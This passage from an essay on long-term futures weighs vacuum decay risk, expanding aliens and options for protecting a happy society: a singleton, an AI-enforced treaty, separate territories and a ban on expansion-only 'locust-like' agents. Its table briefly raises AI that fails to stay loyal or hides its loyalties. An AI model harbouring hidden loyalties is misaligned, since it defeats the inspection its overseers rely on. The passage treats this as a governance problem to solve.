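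The basis for the 80% is also weak. When other readers asked for reasons, the commenter gave a short argument that reaching distant targets in time takes a lot of resources, so whoever gets there first can hold them with a small part of their own. The number did not come from a calculation. The commenter also mentioned a serious counterargument, that the most efficient structures in space may be too large to dodge attacks, so a defender would have to choose between being safe and being productive.

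Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that space warfare favours the defender. Millidge's analysis gives better reasons for this view than intuition, but it compares mature civilisations of roughly equal strength. Humanity lives on one planet with a predictable orbit and has none of the defences the analysis assumes. A happy society founded on Earth this century would need some other form of protection for a long time before it could rely on those defences.

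### Vacuum decay and aliens

Deliberate vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space, would defeat even a perfect border. It would spread at almost the speed of light, so nobody would see it coming, and nobody could stop it once it started. Only regions already receding too fast for it to reach would be safe.

The commenter who gave the 80% estimate guessed, from conversations with well-informed people, that there is about a 40% chance that some agent in our universe could trigger this. No one knows whether it is possible. But if it is, having many independent powers becomes a grave danger. Suppose each of 1,000 territories has a one in a million chance per century of triggering a decay that reaches all the others. The chance that everyone survives a million years is

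e^(−10) ≈ 0.005%.

With a single authority that has the same one in a million chance, the figure is about 99%. The authority would have to inspect every place where anyone could build the necessary equipment, for as long as civilisation lasted.

Hardly anyone would want to destroy everything, including themselves, but someone might threaten to do so to extort resources. Another reader imagined an agent who wants to use resources quickly and triggers a decay within its own region, because rivals with longer plans would have less reason to fight over a place that was about to disappear. The commenter agreed that this was possible in principle.

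Aliens are the other limit on any protection that depends on controlling everyone. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson and three colleagues (2021) estimate when we might meet them. They start by asking why humanity appeared so early. If life has to pass several very unlikely steps before it becomes intelligent, most civilisations should appear much later in the universe's history than ours. They propose that expanding aliens will soon fill the universe and prevent later civilisations from arising, so any civilisation that exists has to be early.

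The model of expanding civilisations has three parameters: how steeply the rate at which they appear rises with time, how common they are, and how fast they expand. Fitting these to the history of life on Earth, when we appeared and the absence of visible aliens suggests that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe's volume. We could meet them in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years, and each would eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A happy civilisation that had stayed in one galaxy would then have a neighbour at least 100,000 times its size. If that neighbour wanted a war for its own sake, a hundredfold defensive advantage wouldn't be enough to protect it.

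Carlsmith isn't convinced, because he finds it simpler to suppose that life is extremely rare and that there may be nobody within reach, though he admits he could be wrong. If expanding aliens exist, he expects a civilisation that had restrained its competitiveness to lose to them or get drawn into a wasteful arms race. This would be a strong reason not to achieve safety at home by permanently giving up growth and new technology. Still, even on Hanson and his colleagues' shortest estimate, a happy society would have about 200 million years to prepare.

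If a society lasts long enough, the expansion of the universe will end the danger from outsiders. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years it will be impossible to travel beyond a few dozen of the nearest galaxies. Whoever controls such a cluster then will never face an outsider again, whether its inhabitants are happy or miserable.

### A ban on locust-like agents

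Carlsmith would prefer to constrain competition, at least where it involves locust-like values. An audience member at his talk suggested forbidding only those values and tolerating all others. That would leave people much more freedom than a government that decided how everyone should live, and Carlsmith agrees that the problem is smaller if only a narrow range of values has an unfair advantage.

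Somebody would still have to enforce the ban. This could be a singleton, the signatories of a treaty or the government of each territory, and each of these arrangements would bring all its own weaknesses. The enforcers would also have to catch a locust before it grew too strong to stop.

A locust-like mind, meaning one that only wants to expand, could be very difficult to recognise, because a utilitarian racing for galaxies may behave exactly like it. Suppose inspectors have a test that is right 99% of the time, and one in 10,000 new minds is locust-like. Among a million new minds, the test would catch 99 of the 100 locusts and miss one. It would also wrongly flag 9,999 others, so only about 1% of the flagged minds would be locusts. The inspectors would have to choose between condemning thousands of innocent minds and releasing some that might multiply without limit.

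They could limit behaviour instead of judging anyone's values, for example by capping how fast any group may reproduce or build weapons. Carlsmith lists such limits among the possible measures. Compliance with a cap is easier to check than a group's motives, but the cap would also bind groups that want to grow in order to create more happy lives. Like a tax on the fastest-growing lineage, it would have to cover everyone.

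There may also be no clear line to enforce. An audience member pointed out that the first locusts will probably be only partly locust-like, and selection could gradually make them more so. A rule against only the extreme case might therefore come too late, but a rule against any desire for power would outlaw much ordinary ambition. Whoever drew the line could also use it against political opponents.

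Unlike the other arrangements, a ban distinguishes between values, but it excludes only those that threaten to take over. It would still allow many terrible societies, such as one run by a sadistic ruler with no wish to expand. Carlsmith treats sadists as a separate problem, and forbidding what they do would need a separate rule.

### What would favour one form of protection over another

Each arrangement depends on facts that nobody has yet established.

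| Protection | What would have to be true | What would strengthen the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | Its founders choose well, its AI stays loyal, and people can still correct its mistakes | Proof that a small group could destroy everything |
| AI-enforced treaty | The parties can inspect one another's AI and sign while none of them can dominate | Reliable ways to find hidden loyalties in AI |
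| Separate territories | Holding territory is much cheaper than taking it, and nobody can trigger vacuum decay | Evidence that mobile habitats can be both safe and productive |
| Ban on locust-like agents | Someone can enforce it and can recognise a locust early | Evidence that only a narrow range of values has a competitive advantage |

Better tools for inspecting AI would make both a singleton and a treaty safer. If those tools arrived while several powers were still roughly equal, a treaty would have the advantage, because no one would have to trust a single ruler. If they arrived only after one power had pulled far ahead, the best option might be to persuade it to accept limits.

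The physics of vacuum decay could matter even more, because it affects how long central control would have to last. If decay is impossible and defence between galaxies is easy, people might need a common authority only until the first settlements were secure. It could prevent a reckless race, set minimum standards for how settlers treat one another and the minds they create, and then let distant societies govern themselves. If a small group could trigger decay, the inspections would have to continue forever, and people who wanted to protect a happy society would have to accept a permanent authority with all the risks that Caplan and Carlsmith describe.
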